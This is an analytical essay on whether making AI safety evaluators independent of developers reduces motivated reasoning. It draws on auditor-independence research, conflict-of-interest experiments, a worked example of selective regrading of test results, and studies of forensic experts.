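# Whether Separating Evaluators from Developers Removes Motivated Reasoning about AI Safety Results

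## What separation means and how a weak safety result gets explained away

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, test these models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. They use the results to decide whether to train a model further, use it inside the company or release it to the public. The evaluator is the person or body that tests the model or judges the evidence about its safety, and at present the developer usually fills that role too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they judge whether the safeguards leave an acceptable amount of risk. Outsiders may also take part, but the developer decides when and how deeply.

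In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a structural conflict of interest when a company that competes on speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to sell. The company's safety staff come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. A common proposal is separation, which means keeping evaluators apart from the developer's product decisions through who employs, pays or appoints them, or whom they report to. Whether separation helps depends a good deal on what goes wrong without it.

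### Motivated reasoning and misreporting

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually while believing oneself fair. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which counts any wish about how a piece of reasoning comes out as a motive and distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. In Kunda's account, people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) likewise holds that people reason their way to the beliefs they want rather than simply adopting them. According to Kunda, they search their memory for facts and rules that would justify the answer to a neutral observer. They don't notice that the search is lopsided, which leaves them with an "illusion of objectivity". If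 they find no decent justification, they accept the unwelcome answer. A safety team whose model must fail no more than 5% of the time therefore has little room for motivated reasoning if the model fails 40% of the time, but plenty if it fails 6% of the time.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. The comparison with men helps rule out another explanation, that heavy consumers may have reasonably doubted the article because they already believed caffeine was harmless. Men presumably held the same prior beliefs but had nothing at stake. Kunda concedes that many other studies in this literature cannot rule out this explanation. It also applies to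 AI teams, because a team that has watched a model behave well for months has some reason to doubt one bad test.

Strategic misreporting means saying something you don't believe in order to gain an advantage. An evaluator who believes the failure rate is 6% but writes 4.5% is misreporting, while a colleague who has talked himself into believing 4.5% is not, though a reader could not tell their reports apart. Because misreporting is a choice, fines, exposure or the prospect of a second measurement can deter it. These threats have much less effect on the colleague, who believes his figure and expects it to hold up if checked.

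MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* applies this argument to accountants. The profession's code forbids auditors to knowingly misrepresent facts, but the article argues that most of the bias enters earlier, while auditors are forming their judgments, and that they are unaware of it. The main evidence is a series of experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues, who gave participants the file of a lawsuit over a car and motorcycle collision, assigned each the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially more than defendants. Paying people for accurate predictions made no measurable difference, and teaching them about the bias led them to expect it in their opponents. The gap shrank substantially when participants learned their role only after reading the file. This finding most favours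 separation, because it suggests that people judge evidence with less bias when they don't yet have a side. However, the participants were playing parts in a negotiation, which differs considerably from professional evaluation, and the experiments don't establish the "impossibility" in the article's title.

The two remedies also overlap a little. Kunda reviews experiments by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. So accountability can sometimes improve the judging itself. But the participants, unlike a developer's staff, had no preferred answer.

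### Sixty failures in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 1,000 trials to see how often a model behaves unsafely, with a limit of 5%. An automatic grader marks 60 trials as failures, or 6.0%. The team is puzzled because earlier versions did better, so it reads the 60 transcripts and finds that the grader misread a harmless answer in 15 of them. It reclassifies those 15 and reports 45 failures, or 4.5%. The team doesn't read the 940 passes, which include 12 trials where the grader missed unsafe behavior. Correcting both kinds of error gives 60 − 15 + 12 = 57 failures, or 5.7%, which is over the limit.

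Nobody lied and all 15 corrections were right, but the team checked only the trials marked as failures, so its corrections could only lower the count. If *N* is the number of trials, *F* the number the grader marked as failures, *a* the number of false alarms among them and *b* the number of failures it missed, the true failure rate is (*F* − *a* + *b*)/*N*. Checking only the marked failures gives (*F* − *a*)/*N*, which is too low by *b*/*N* however carefully the team reads. Here the shortfall is 1.2 percentage points. The corrections made the estimate worse, since the raw figure of 6.0% was off by only 0.3 points.

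The passes contained nearly as many grading mistakes as the marked failures because there were so many more of them. But only 1.3% of the passes were wrong, against a quarter of the marked failures, so reading passes would have felt like a waste of time. The team re-examined the grades only because 6.0% was bad news. If the grader had initially marked 45 failures, the team would have reported 4.5% without checking.

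Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, calls this habit asymmetric attention and cites two studies of it among working scientists. The first, from 2004, followed three molecular-biology laboratories through 165 experiments. When results did not match expectations, the scientists blamed their method 88% of the time; results that did match got little or no scrutiny. The second, from 2011, checked the p-values (a common measure of statistical certainty) in more than 250 psychology papers. More than one in ten was wrong, and among the errors large enough to change whether a result counted as significant, over 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. The second study is stronger evidence because the scientists in the first may often have been right to blame their method, whereas honest errors should fall about equally in both directions if researchers check all their results with equal care.

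Other writers call this disconfirmation bias. *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias*, a 2017 chapter, treats it as an asymmetric bias against one conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996) took it as already widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine an argument, and set out to model how. Much of this research concerns results that people *expect*, which need not be results they *want*, though in a developer's safety team the two will often coincide.

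The team in the example could have avoided its mistake without an outsider, either by deciding beforehand to re-read a random sample of both passes and failures or by working blind. Nuzzo describes how a group of astrophysicists had a computer shift their data by an amount that stayed hidden until everyone had agreed on the analysis, so that nobody could adjust the analysis to get the answer they wanted. These methods are alternatives to separation, and an insider who grades blind might well do better than an outsider who knows what the client hopes for.

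Selective re-grading is one form of explaining away, which means looking for reasons to discount an unwelcome result that one would not have looked for if the result had been welcome. The team might instead have kept the 6.0% figure and called the test unrealistic because no real user writes such prompts. That could be true, but the same prompts also produced the 940 passes, and the team would probably have reported a 2% result from the same test without comment.

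The team might have run the test again. Suppose the true rate is 5.7% and the grading is perfect. A new run of 1,000 trials would still show a rate of 5% or less about 19% of the time by chance, and at least one of three new runs would do so about 47% of the time. The team only has to believe that the lucky run had the cleaner set-up to report it in good faith.

It might have moved the threshold, reasoning that 5% was an arbitrary choice and 7% is just as easy to defend. Or it might have cited other evidence, such as the model's good results on different tests and the lack of complaints. The Frontier Model Forum includes two habits of this sort among the common flaws in safety arguments: using supportive data selectively while dismissing contrary findings, and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

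Any of these moves may be justified in a given case. A move counts as explaining away if the team would not have made it after a good result, but nobody can observe what a team would have done with a result it did not get. A single safety report will therefore rarely prove motivated reasoning. Comparing many judgements made under different arrangements provides better evidence.

### Degrees of separation

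Separation comes in degrees, and the arrangements differ in who picks the evaluator, who pays, and what might still pull on the evaluator's judgement.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What may still pull on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the company | Developer | Developer, in salaries | Careers, colleagues, a stake in the company's success |
| Outside firm that the developer hires | Developer | Developer, in fees | The next contract |
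| Unpaid outside body | Developer, by granting access | Donors or grants | Access to the next model |
| Evaluator whom someone else assigns | Regulator or other third party | Developer or a common fund | Good relations with the industry |
| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | Politics, and access where testing is voluntary |

The outside firm works under the auditee-pays model, familiar from company accounts, in which an organisation chooses and pays its own examiner. MIT Sloan Management Review points out that clients can hire and fire their auditors at will. The reforms listed in its article follow the same progression as the table. An outside body could appoint the auditors or set their fees or, most drastically, government agencies could do the audits themselves. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways of paying for audits, along with standard terms that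 stop developers shopping for a friendly auditor and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors.

Evaluators can depend on developers for more than money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its resources, which include computing power, data, funding and access to the model. They examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators with authority over the design but not the resources never reached more than partial independence. The study coded documents and did not measure bias, but it suggests that the levels of separation in the table are not in strict order. For example, a charity that takes no fee but needs the developer's permission to see the next model may be easier to pressure than a firm with fifty clients.

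An evaluator separate from the developer still has motives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes political and ideological conflicts of interest as well as financial ones. Disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who has built a reputation on warning about AI could explain away a good result the same way the team in the example explained away a bad one.

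Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if no outside interest biases her judgement, and in appearance if a stranger who knew all her ties would see no reason to doubt her. Rules about fees, contracts and past employers address appearance, because outsiders can check those things but not a state of mind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, recommends at a minimum that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts and take no payment that depends on the outcome. An evaluator could do all of that and still badly want the company's good opinion. An employee who grades transcripts blind may be independent in fact, but few outsiders would believe it.

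### Producing facts and reviewing evidence

Evaluators run tests or investigations that yield new evidence, and they judge whether existing evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Buck, of the research organisation Redwood, distinguishes these jobs as "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" in a post on the forum LessWrong. He classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR, an independent evaluator, and of the UK's AI Security Institute as fact generation, and METR's review of a risk report from the developer Anthropic as evidence analysis. He thinks the two jobs require different skills and finds it odd that much of the literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, does not distinguish them. He also suspects that outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts and that the company should produce the rest.

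If he is right about that share, most outside evaluators will be reasoning from material that the developer has already filtered. In the invented example, an outsider who re-graded all 1,000 transcripts would find the 12 missed failures. An outsider who received a report of a 4.5% failure rate, with no account of how the team arrived at it, would have no reason to object, however impartial they were. If they learned that the team had corrected 15 failures, they could at least ask whether anybody had checked the passes.

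"Separation works" can therefore mean three things. The first is that the evaluator's judgement is less biased, so she would examine passes and failures with the same care whether the first count was above or below the limit.

The second is that the published finding is more accurate, so that readers see 5.7% instead of 4.5%. An impartial evaluator with poor access can still publish a wrong number, and a more accurate number does not prove that the evaluator was less biased. Brundage and colleagues say internal testing falls short because of the developer's incentives and the limits of its understanding. An outsider who brings only fresh expertise can make the number more accurate without being any less partial than the developer.

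The third is that the developer's decision changes. A published result of 5.7% is over the limit, and the developer can either hold the model back and fix it or raise the limit to 6% and launch on schedule.

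## What theories of bias and incentives predict

Most of the theory about separating evaluators from those they evaluate comes from company accounting. American law has required outside audits since the 1930s but lets companies hire and pay their own auditors. Academics were already debating this arrangement when the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 made the debate public. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that Enron later corrected, cutting its reported profits by $650 million. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that this was neither the first such failure nor the largest. Andersen also audited Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and WorldCom, which revised its profits down by $9 billion.

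Auditors may approve bad accounts because it pays, or because they have come to believe the accounts are sound. A company can also get a favourable opinion from unbiased auditors if it is free to choose among them. These explanations call for different remedies, and they apply to AI evaluators as much as to auditors.

### When misreporting pays

Economists usually assume that an evaluator forms a correct judgement and then decides whether to report it. Let *B* be the value of the business she keeps by giving a favourable report, *p* the chance that somebody exposes a false one, and *L* what exposure would cost her. Misreporting pays when

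*B* > *p* × *L*

*B* is smaller than the total fee. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 argument about what *B* includes. A new auditor bids low to win a client, loses money in the first year while learning the client's business, and recovers the loss through later fees that exceed her costs. *B* consists of those later profits, which she forfeits if the client leaves. But if anyone catches her cheating for one client, she may also lose the profits from all the others, which belong in *L*. DeAngelo compared the profits from these other clients to a bond that the auditor posts to guarantee her good behaviour.

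Suppose that each client is worth $2 million in future profits, that a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and that exposure costs the firm $10 million in damages plus all its other clients. A firm with 20 clients would lose 10 + (19 × 2) = $48 million if exposed. Its expected loss is $4.8 million, more than the $2 million it would gain by keeping the client, so it reports honestly. A firm with three clients would lose only $14 million. Its expected loss is $1.4 million, so the false report is profitable. Since only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, an evaluator that specialises in those models looks more like the small firm.

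If *p* and *L* are high enough, evaluators will be honest even when the developer picks and pays them, and separation adds little. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), a report for the American accountants' professional body, argued that the six largest firms were in roughly this position. Lawsuits cost those firms $1.08 billion in 1993, or 19% of their accounting and auditing revenue, although insurance reduced the net cost to 12%. In 1992 awards and settlements came to $186,000 per partner, against average earnings of $212,000. By 1996 the firms also had more than $6 billion a year in audit revenue to protect. These figures show that *L* was large, but they are weaker evidence that it deterred anyone, because investors brought many of the lawsuits over audits they thought had failed.

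*Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tests this more directly. Among companies that might be in financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn about the survival of their larger clients. If auditors mainly feared losing fees, they should have been less likely to warn about those clients. The finding fits the inequality, since a large client's failure presumably does more harm to an auditor's reputation, but it can't show whether auditors gave enough warnings overall.

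Reputation is a limited safeguard. In a model by McLennan and Park, auditors with a reputation for honesty refuse bribes to protect it. Auditors without that reputation accept bribes, because even persistent refusal would not earn them a good name. This is discouraging for AI evaluation, a young field in which few firms have had time to build a reputation.

The person who makes the judgement may also have different incentives from her firm. MIT Sloan Management Review describes Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain that overstated its earnings by $985 million without its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, noticing. Investors who sued claimed that the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing after he sold too few of its services. If so, he had a strong personal reason to keep the client, while his colleagues bore much of the cost of failure. Antle and colleagues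 leave this problem largely to each firm's internal controls.

### Bias that penalties don't reach

The inequality assumes that the evaluator knows her report is false. If motivated reasoning has convinced her that it is true, she will estimate *p* as close to zero, and raising the penalty from $48 million to $480 million will have little effect. Bazerman and Lowenstein made this argument to the SEC in 2000 in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, concluding that attempts to deter the bias were "doomed to failure".

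That is a little too strong, because an honest evaluator knows she makes mistakes, and a penalty for any wrong answer gives her a reason to check more carefully. But the extra care doesn't help if she applies it only to unwelcome results, as the safety team in the earlier example did.

Ambiguity, familiarity and delayed consequences make the bias worse, according to the accounting professor James Martin's summary of *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. The more room there is for interpretation, the more easily people reach the answer that suits them. In one survey, 67% of audit partners reported negotiating with at least half their clients over how to account for various items. An auditor also knows the managers whom an unfavourable report would hurt, but has never met the investors whom a wrongly favourable one would hurt. An unfavourable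 report would lose her the client now, whereas any harm to investors is uncertain and years away. An AI evaluator who works closely with a developer's safety team is in much the same position.

Moore and colleagues call the result moral seduction, a process in which pressure builds gradually and professionals slant their conclusions without noticing. Their example follows an auditor over four years. In the first year, she lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, she overlooks a practice just past the edge, partly because objecting would call her earlier decision into question. In the third, she approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are hiding what they did.

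So motivated reasoning can turn into deliberate misreporting, and penalties may not deter it. In the first year, she doesn't think they apply to her. By the third, she must choose between a certain loss if she admits her errors and a larger loss that may never come. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people in that position tend to risk the larger loss. A heavier penalty for past errors could therefore give her more reason to hide them. The four-year story is a hypothesis, though, and the paper lists it among the predictions researchers should test.

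Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. They therefore want auditors to make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's. The finding also bears on evidence review, in which an evaluator reads a developer's risk report and decides whether to endorse it.

People also reason more self-critically when they must answer to experts whose judgment they respect and whose views they can't guess. When they know what the audience wants, they find reasons to agree with it. Auditors answer every day to clients and bosses whose wishes are obvious, but they rarely have to answer to a court, and only years later.

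Unconscious bias alone doesn't explain the Andersen cases. American regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures at Waste Management. In the Enron case, people at the highest levels of Andersen overruled recommendations from the firm's own Professional Standards Group. Evidently some people inside the firm saw a problem but lacked the authority to act on it. Less biased evaluators would not have helped much if the same executives could overrule them.

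### Replies from accounting scholars

The SEC cited the "impossibility" article in 2000 when it proposed restricting the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients. Arthur Andersen (2000) opposed the rule in a formal comment that drew on several academics, a little over a year before its client Enron went bankrupt. One of the academics, Don Kleinmuntz, thought it simplistic to reduce an auditor's motives to her fees. The profession's rules forbid fees that depend on an audit's outcome, and firms also judge their staff on quality. A risk that looks tiny for one client becomes substantial across a large firm's whole portfolio, which gives senior partners a reason to build systems that hold everyone else accountable. This is the best answer to the Phar-Mor problem, because these systems pass the firm's potential losses down to the people who make the judgements.

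Kleinmuntz also observed that auditors would still want next year's audit fee if consulting were banned. Bazerman and Lowenstein agreed, saying auditors would still depend on the companies that hire and fire them. Andersen treated this as a reason to reject the rule, while Bazerman and Lowenstein wanted to go further.

Another academic, Urton Anderson, objected that the psychologists had studied individuals, whereas auditors work in teams inside firms that check their work. He cited an experiment by Ron King in which participants had a financial incentive that would normally bias them. The group's goal was to keep "damages" low. King let participants talk during the instructions and told them that the group would learn at the end who had the highest damages. Under these conditions, the bias disappeared. King's result counts against the claim that independence is impossible, and it suggests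 that professional norms can offset self-interest. But his groups had a goal that opposed the bias. A team whose shared goal is to keep a client, or to launch a model on time, would presumably push its members toward the bias.

The dispute continued after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, argued that Moore and colleagues had given too little weight to how the reforms changed the behaviour of clients as well as auditors. The Act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally liable for inaccurate reports. If that makes the accounts more honest before the auditor sees them, fewer audits will fail even if auditors remain just as biased. Nelson wanted more research before further changes. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*,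 answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable system. They may be right, but their reply doesn't address his point about clients.

Nelson had some reason to ask for more evidence. Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire its auditor harms audits is only indirect, and that studies of consulting fees have produced conflicting results. Palmrose, who holds an auditing chair named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, and a co-author criticised the SEC for signalling that large consulting fees alone indicated a loss of independence.

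### Why reform stalls

Moore and colleagues also propose what they call issue-cycle theory to explain why governments leave such conflicts in place. On their account, a few accounting firms stand to lose a lot from reform while millions of investors each stand to gain a little, so the firms organise and the investors mostly don't. When an industry overreaches and inflicts visible losses on influential people, legislators respond to the scandal. Once the outrage fades, the industry resumes lobbying over the details of the rules.

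Events after the SEC's 2000 proposal followed this pattern closely. Forty-six members of Congress wrote or called to question it, and some threatened the SEC's funding. The large accounting firms and their trade association had put more than $38 million into politics since 1989. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC a letter defending Andersen's double role as auditor and consultant. Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron had written the letter for him. The SEC settled for a rule that let auditors keep consulting if their clients disclosed the fees.

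Sarbanes-Oxley was passed only after Enron, and Moore and colleagues think it improved the appearance of independence more than independence itself. For example, the Act requires the lead audit partner to change every five years but lets the company keep the same audit firm. They are also doubtful about disclosure, because advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel freer to give biased advice, and the people they advise don't know how much to discount the advice.

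Issue-cycle theory is hard to test because it is consistent with both reform and the lack of it. For AI evaluation, it implies that strong rules are most likely to pass soon after a visible failure, and that the details of those rules will deserve more attention than their announcement.

### Choosing among honest evaluators

A developer can get the answer it wants even if every evaluator is honest and unbiased. Suppose evaluators score a model's risk, and a score below 50 passes. The model's true score is 60, so it should fail. Each evaluator's score has a random error that is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 50 and 70. A single evaluator will pass the model 16% of the time.

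Now suppose that the developer commissions five evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes only the most favourable score. The model fails only if all five evaluators fail it. The chance of that is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so the model passes 58% of the time. In general, if one evaluator passes it with probability *q*, the best of *k* evaluators passes it with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

The chance that at least one honest evaluator passes the model is 29% with two evaluators and 82% with ten. A single evaluator would have to shift her scores by 12 points in the model's favor to pass it as often as at least one of five honest evaluators would. The same arithmetic applies when a safety team repeats a test until it gets a good run.

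Readers also learn less from a pass. A safe model with a true score of 40 would pass a single evaluator 84% of the time, about five times as often as the unsafe one. The most favorable of five evaluators would pass the safe model almost every time, but only 1.7 times as often as the unsafe one.

These figures depend on the evaluators making unrelated mistakes. If half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as a flawed set of test questions, the best of five passes the unsafe model about 41% of the time instead of 58%. The figures also depend on honest experts disagreeing a good deal. According to Martin, the magazine *Money* used to send one hypothetical tax return to 30 to 50 tax professionals every year and always got a wide range of answers.

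The developer must also know something about the scores before it chooses. If it picks one evaluator blindly and publishes whatever she finds, the chance of a pass goes back to 16%. But a developer rarely has to buy five full evaluations to predict who will be lenient, because it can look at how strict each evaluator was with other companies, or replace one who was strict with its last model. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report.

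The developer may do all this in good faith. A team with one favorable report and four unfavorable ones may conclude that the four evaluators didn't understand the model, dismissing them much as it might explain away bad test results. Over several years, work would shift from strict evaluators to lenient ones, even though no evaluator had changed her mind.

Extra evaluators do no harm if readers see every score. The average of five independent scores would fall below 50 only 1.3% of the time. A rule requiring developers to publish every evaluation they commission would therefore remove much of the problem. Developers could still choose their evaluators, so they could favour those with a lenient record.

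### Penalties, relationships and choice

The remedies differ in which of these problems they reach.

| What goes wrong | Heavier penalties or more checks | Ending the evaluator's dependence on the developer | Letting somebody else assign the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator misreports because it pays | Works if exposure is likely enough | Works, because there is less business to protect | Helps, because the developer can't reward her with the next contract |
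| The evaluator is biased and doesn't know it | Little effect | Should reduce the bias | Helps if she also has no hope of later work or a job |
| The developer picks the most favourable of several honest evaluators | No effect on the evaluators, who did nothing wrong | No effect while the developer still picks | Works |

Actual proposals combine these remedies. Moore and colleagues suggest that an audit firm serve a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the client can't dismiss it, and that a different firm then take over. Auditors would sell no other services and could not take jobs with the companies they audit. These rules would weaken the relationship between auditor and client considerably, but the company would still choose its auditor at the start of each term. Moore and colleagues would give that choice to a committee of the board instead of managers, which helps only if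 the committee cares less about a favourable answer than the managers do.

Joshua Ronen proposed replacing compulsory audits with insurance against inaccurate accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor and would have good reason to pick a strict one, since it would have to pay if the accounts were wrong. For AI, this would require an insurer that could price the harm a model might do.

Separation may also make evaluations less accurate. Opponents of compulsory auditor rotation argue that a new auditor knows less about the client and will miss more. Moore and colleagues think this risk is overstated but describe the research on rotation as mixed. The loss of accuracy could be greater with AI models, because a new evaluator may need weeks of access and help from the developer's staff before she can test anything properly.

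The explanations also lead to different predictions. If misreporting is the main problem, back-checks should improve reports even if the developer picks and pays the evaluator. If unconscious bias is the main problem, it should persist even when people are rewarded for accuracy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in experiments published in 2010. If selection is the main problem, assigning evaluators at random should help even if their pay and clients stay the same. Reforms outside the laboratory seldom change one thing at a time. For example, a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who assigned them, who paid them and who checked their work at the same time.

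## Laboratory experiments on experts who serve a client

Researchers can give all participants the same evidence and vary only which client they work for. They can also reward accuracy in private, which helps to show whether a client's interests change what people believe or only what they say. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that used these methods, one with professional auditors and two with people recruited through newspaper and campus advertisements.

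### Auditors with different clients

In the experiment on auditors, 139 people from one of America's four largest accounting firms took part, and nine later withdrew their answers. They read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting-goods chain sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all $1.28 million in fees as income for the current year. The auditors had to decide whether to accept the company's figures and say what they thought the right figures were. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in the company.

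Across five cases, auditors approved the accounts 29% of the time when they worked for the company and 21% when they worked for the investor. If the client made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time (p = .037).

The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company when it was their client, but Moore and colleagues report this difference as not significant (p = .081). The test statistic printed beside it (F = 4.07) would give p = .046, which is significant by the usual standard, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The printed averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about .07, so "not significant" is probably right.

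The 8-point gap in approvals could understate the bias in real audits. The client was hypothetical, and nobody asked the auditors to justify their answers. The auditors also had reason to be on guard. All of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected the company's accounting nearly three-quarters of the time, whereas real auditors approve the vast majority of accounts. But two of the five investor versions asked for an "objective" appraisal and the company versions did not, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

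It isn't clear which auditors were more accurate, because the cases had no agreed answer. Every auditor also had a client. An investor presumably wants the truth, but may also prefer an auditor who errs on the side of caution.

Half the auditors worked out their own figures before they saw the company's, and the rest did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference to how well they resisted the company's figures. By contrast, a dissertation, *The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, reports that forming an explicit expectation before reviewing the previous year's audit work led to more disagreement with it, though more disagreement isn't always better judgement. It remains an open question whether an AI evaluator should test a model before reading the developer's conclusions about it.

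### Paying agents to be accurate

For their next experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report on E-Settle, a company that settled disputes online. The buyer and seller each wrote down what they thought the company was worth. Their agents then endorsed or revised these valuations, and the buyer and seller negotiated a price, which determined how much they earned.

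The agents also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and they were asked to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that figure would receive an extra $3.

Agents who had only been arguing for their clients could now give their own view. But the sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages fell outside the range that earned the bonus.

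The agents were partly aware of this bias. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how much their role had biased their private valuation at 4.6 on average. In dollars, however, the sellers' agents guessed that their role had raised their valuation by $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents guessed that it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. The buyers' agents were actually $4.2 million below the professors. The article reports that the sellers' agents were $2.9 million above the professors, although the average of $17.6 million it gives implies a difference of $3.6 million. Agents could also bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and those who were close were no more likely to bet than those who were far off.

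Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains or losses on the price, and some could earn up to $10 more if the client gave them future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. But with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect, so it is poor evidence that money doesn't matter.

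Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. About half of those with a flat fee or a share of the gains endorsed the client's valuation outright, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. Two-thirds of the revisions this last group suggested were towards a more extreme figure, so these agents weren't being stricter. An evaluator's record of disagreeing with clients is therefore weak evidence of her independence unless one also knows in which direction she disagreed.

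These private valuations are good evidence that bias can persist when misreporting no longer pays. But the bonus was tiny, and no agent faced a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Moore and colleagues also concede that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients.

Part of the effect may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, rather than motivated reasoning. Each agent read her client's valuation before writing her own, and the agents' private valuations followed their clients' figures fairly closely (a correlation of 0.63). But a significant gap between the two sides remained after the researchers adjusted for this. An AI evaluator who starts from the developer's estimate of a risk might also be pulled towards it, even if she had no interest in pleasing the developer.

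### Agents who never met their client

In the last experiment, another 112 people valued E-Settle, and every agent received a flat $9. Moore and colleagues varied how close the agents were to their clients. Some agents spent a few minutes getting to know the client, some sat beside the client but only exchanged paperwork, and some never met the client and sent everything through the experimenter.

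The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million for the buyers' agents. How well they knew the client made no significant difference. In an additional test, Moore and colleagues combined all the agents who had met their clients and compared them with those who had not. Private valuations strayed from $14 million in the client's favour by an average of $3.52 million in the first group and $1.39 million in the second.

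This is the closest any of the three experiments comes to testing separation. Everyone had the same evidence, task and fee, so the comparison isolates the effect of personal contact in a way that a real change of evaluator rarely would. At face value, removing personal contact cut the bias by about 60%.

The result was not significant (p = .11), and the printed figures are consistent with anything from a reduction of about $4.8 million to an increase of about $0.5 million. The experiment had 56 agents, but it would have needed roughly 170 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The researchers also made this comparison after their main test found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

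Even a clear result would have covered only one part of separation, not meeting the client. The agents who never met their clients still knew which side they were on, read the client's valuation and gave the client advice. An independent AI evaluator might do none of these. The agents who did meet their clients knew them for only minutes, while the theory of moral seduction concerns pressure that builds over years.

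The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations, again with pay for accuracy, which allows a rough comparison with their agents. The sellers valued the company at $18.4 million and the buyers at $11.0 million, a gap of $7.4 million. The gap between their agents, who had no financial stake in the price, was $5.2 million, or about 30% smaller. The true reduction may be less than that, because the article's table gives almost the same figures for the buyers' and sellers' *public* valuations, while the text puts the public gap at $5.6 million.

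Moore and colleagues conclude that eliminating partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest. Their experiments show that a flat fee and a request to be impartial are not enough. But every participant had an allegiance, so the experiments didn't test what happens without one.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists advise courts on matters such as how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In an American trial, the prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert, and studies of real cases have found that experts tend to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science points out in *Predicting Sexual Crime*, so selection alone could explain the pattern.

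In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ruled out selection by assigning experts to a side at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and deceived them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments: the Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R), on which a clinician rates traits such as lack of remorse, and the Static-99R, which adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions.

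Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, enough to put the average prosecution expert above roughly 80% of the defence experts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the average PCL-R scores on the three main cases differed by about three points on a 40-point scale. In nearly a third of random pairs with one expert from each side, the prosecution's expert would score the offender more than six points higher.

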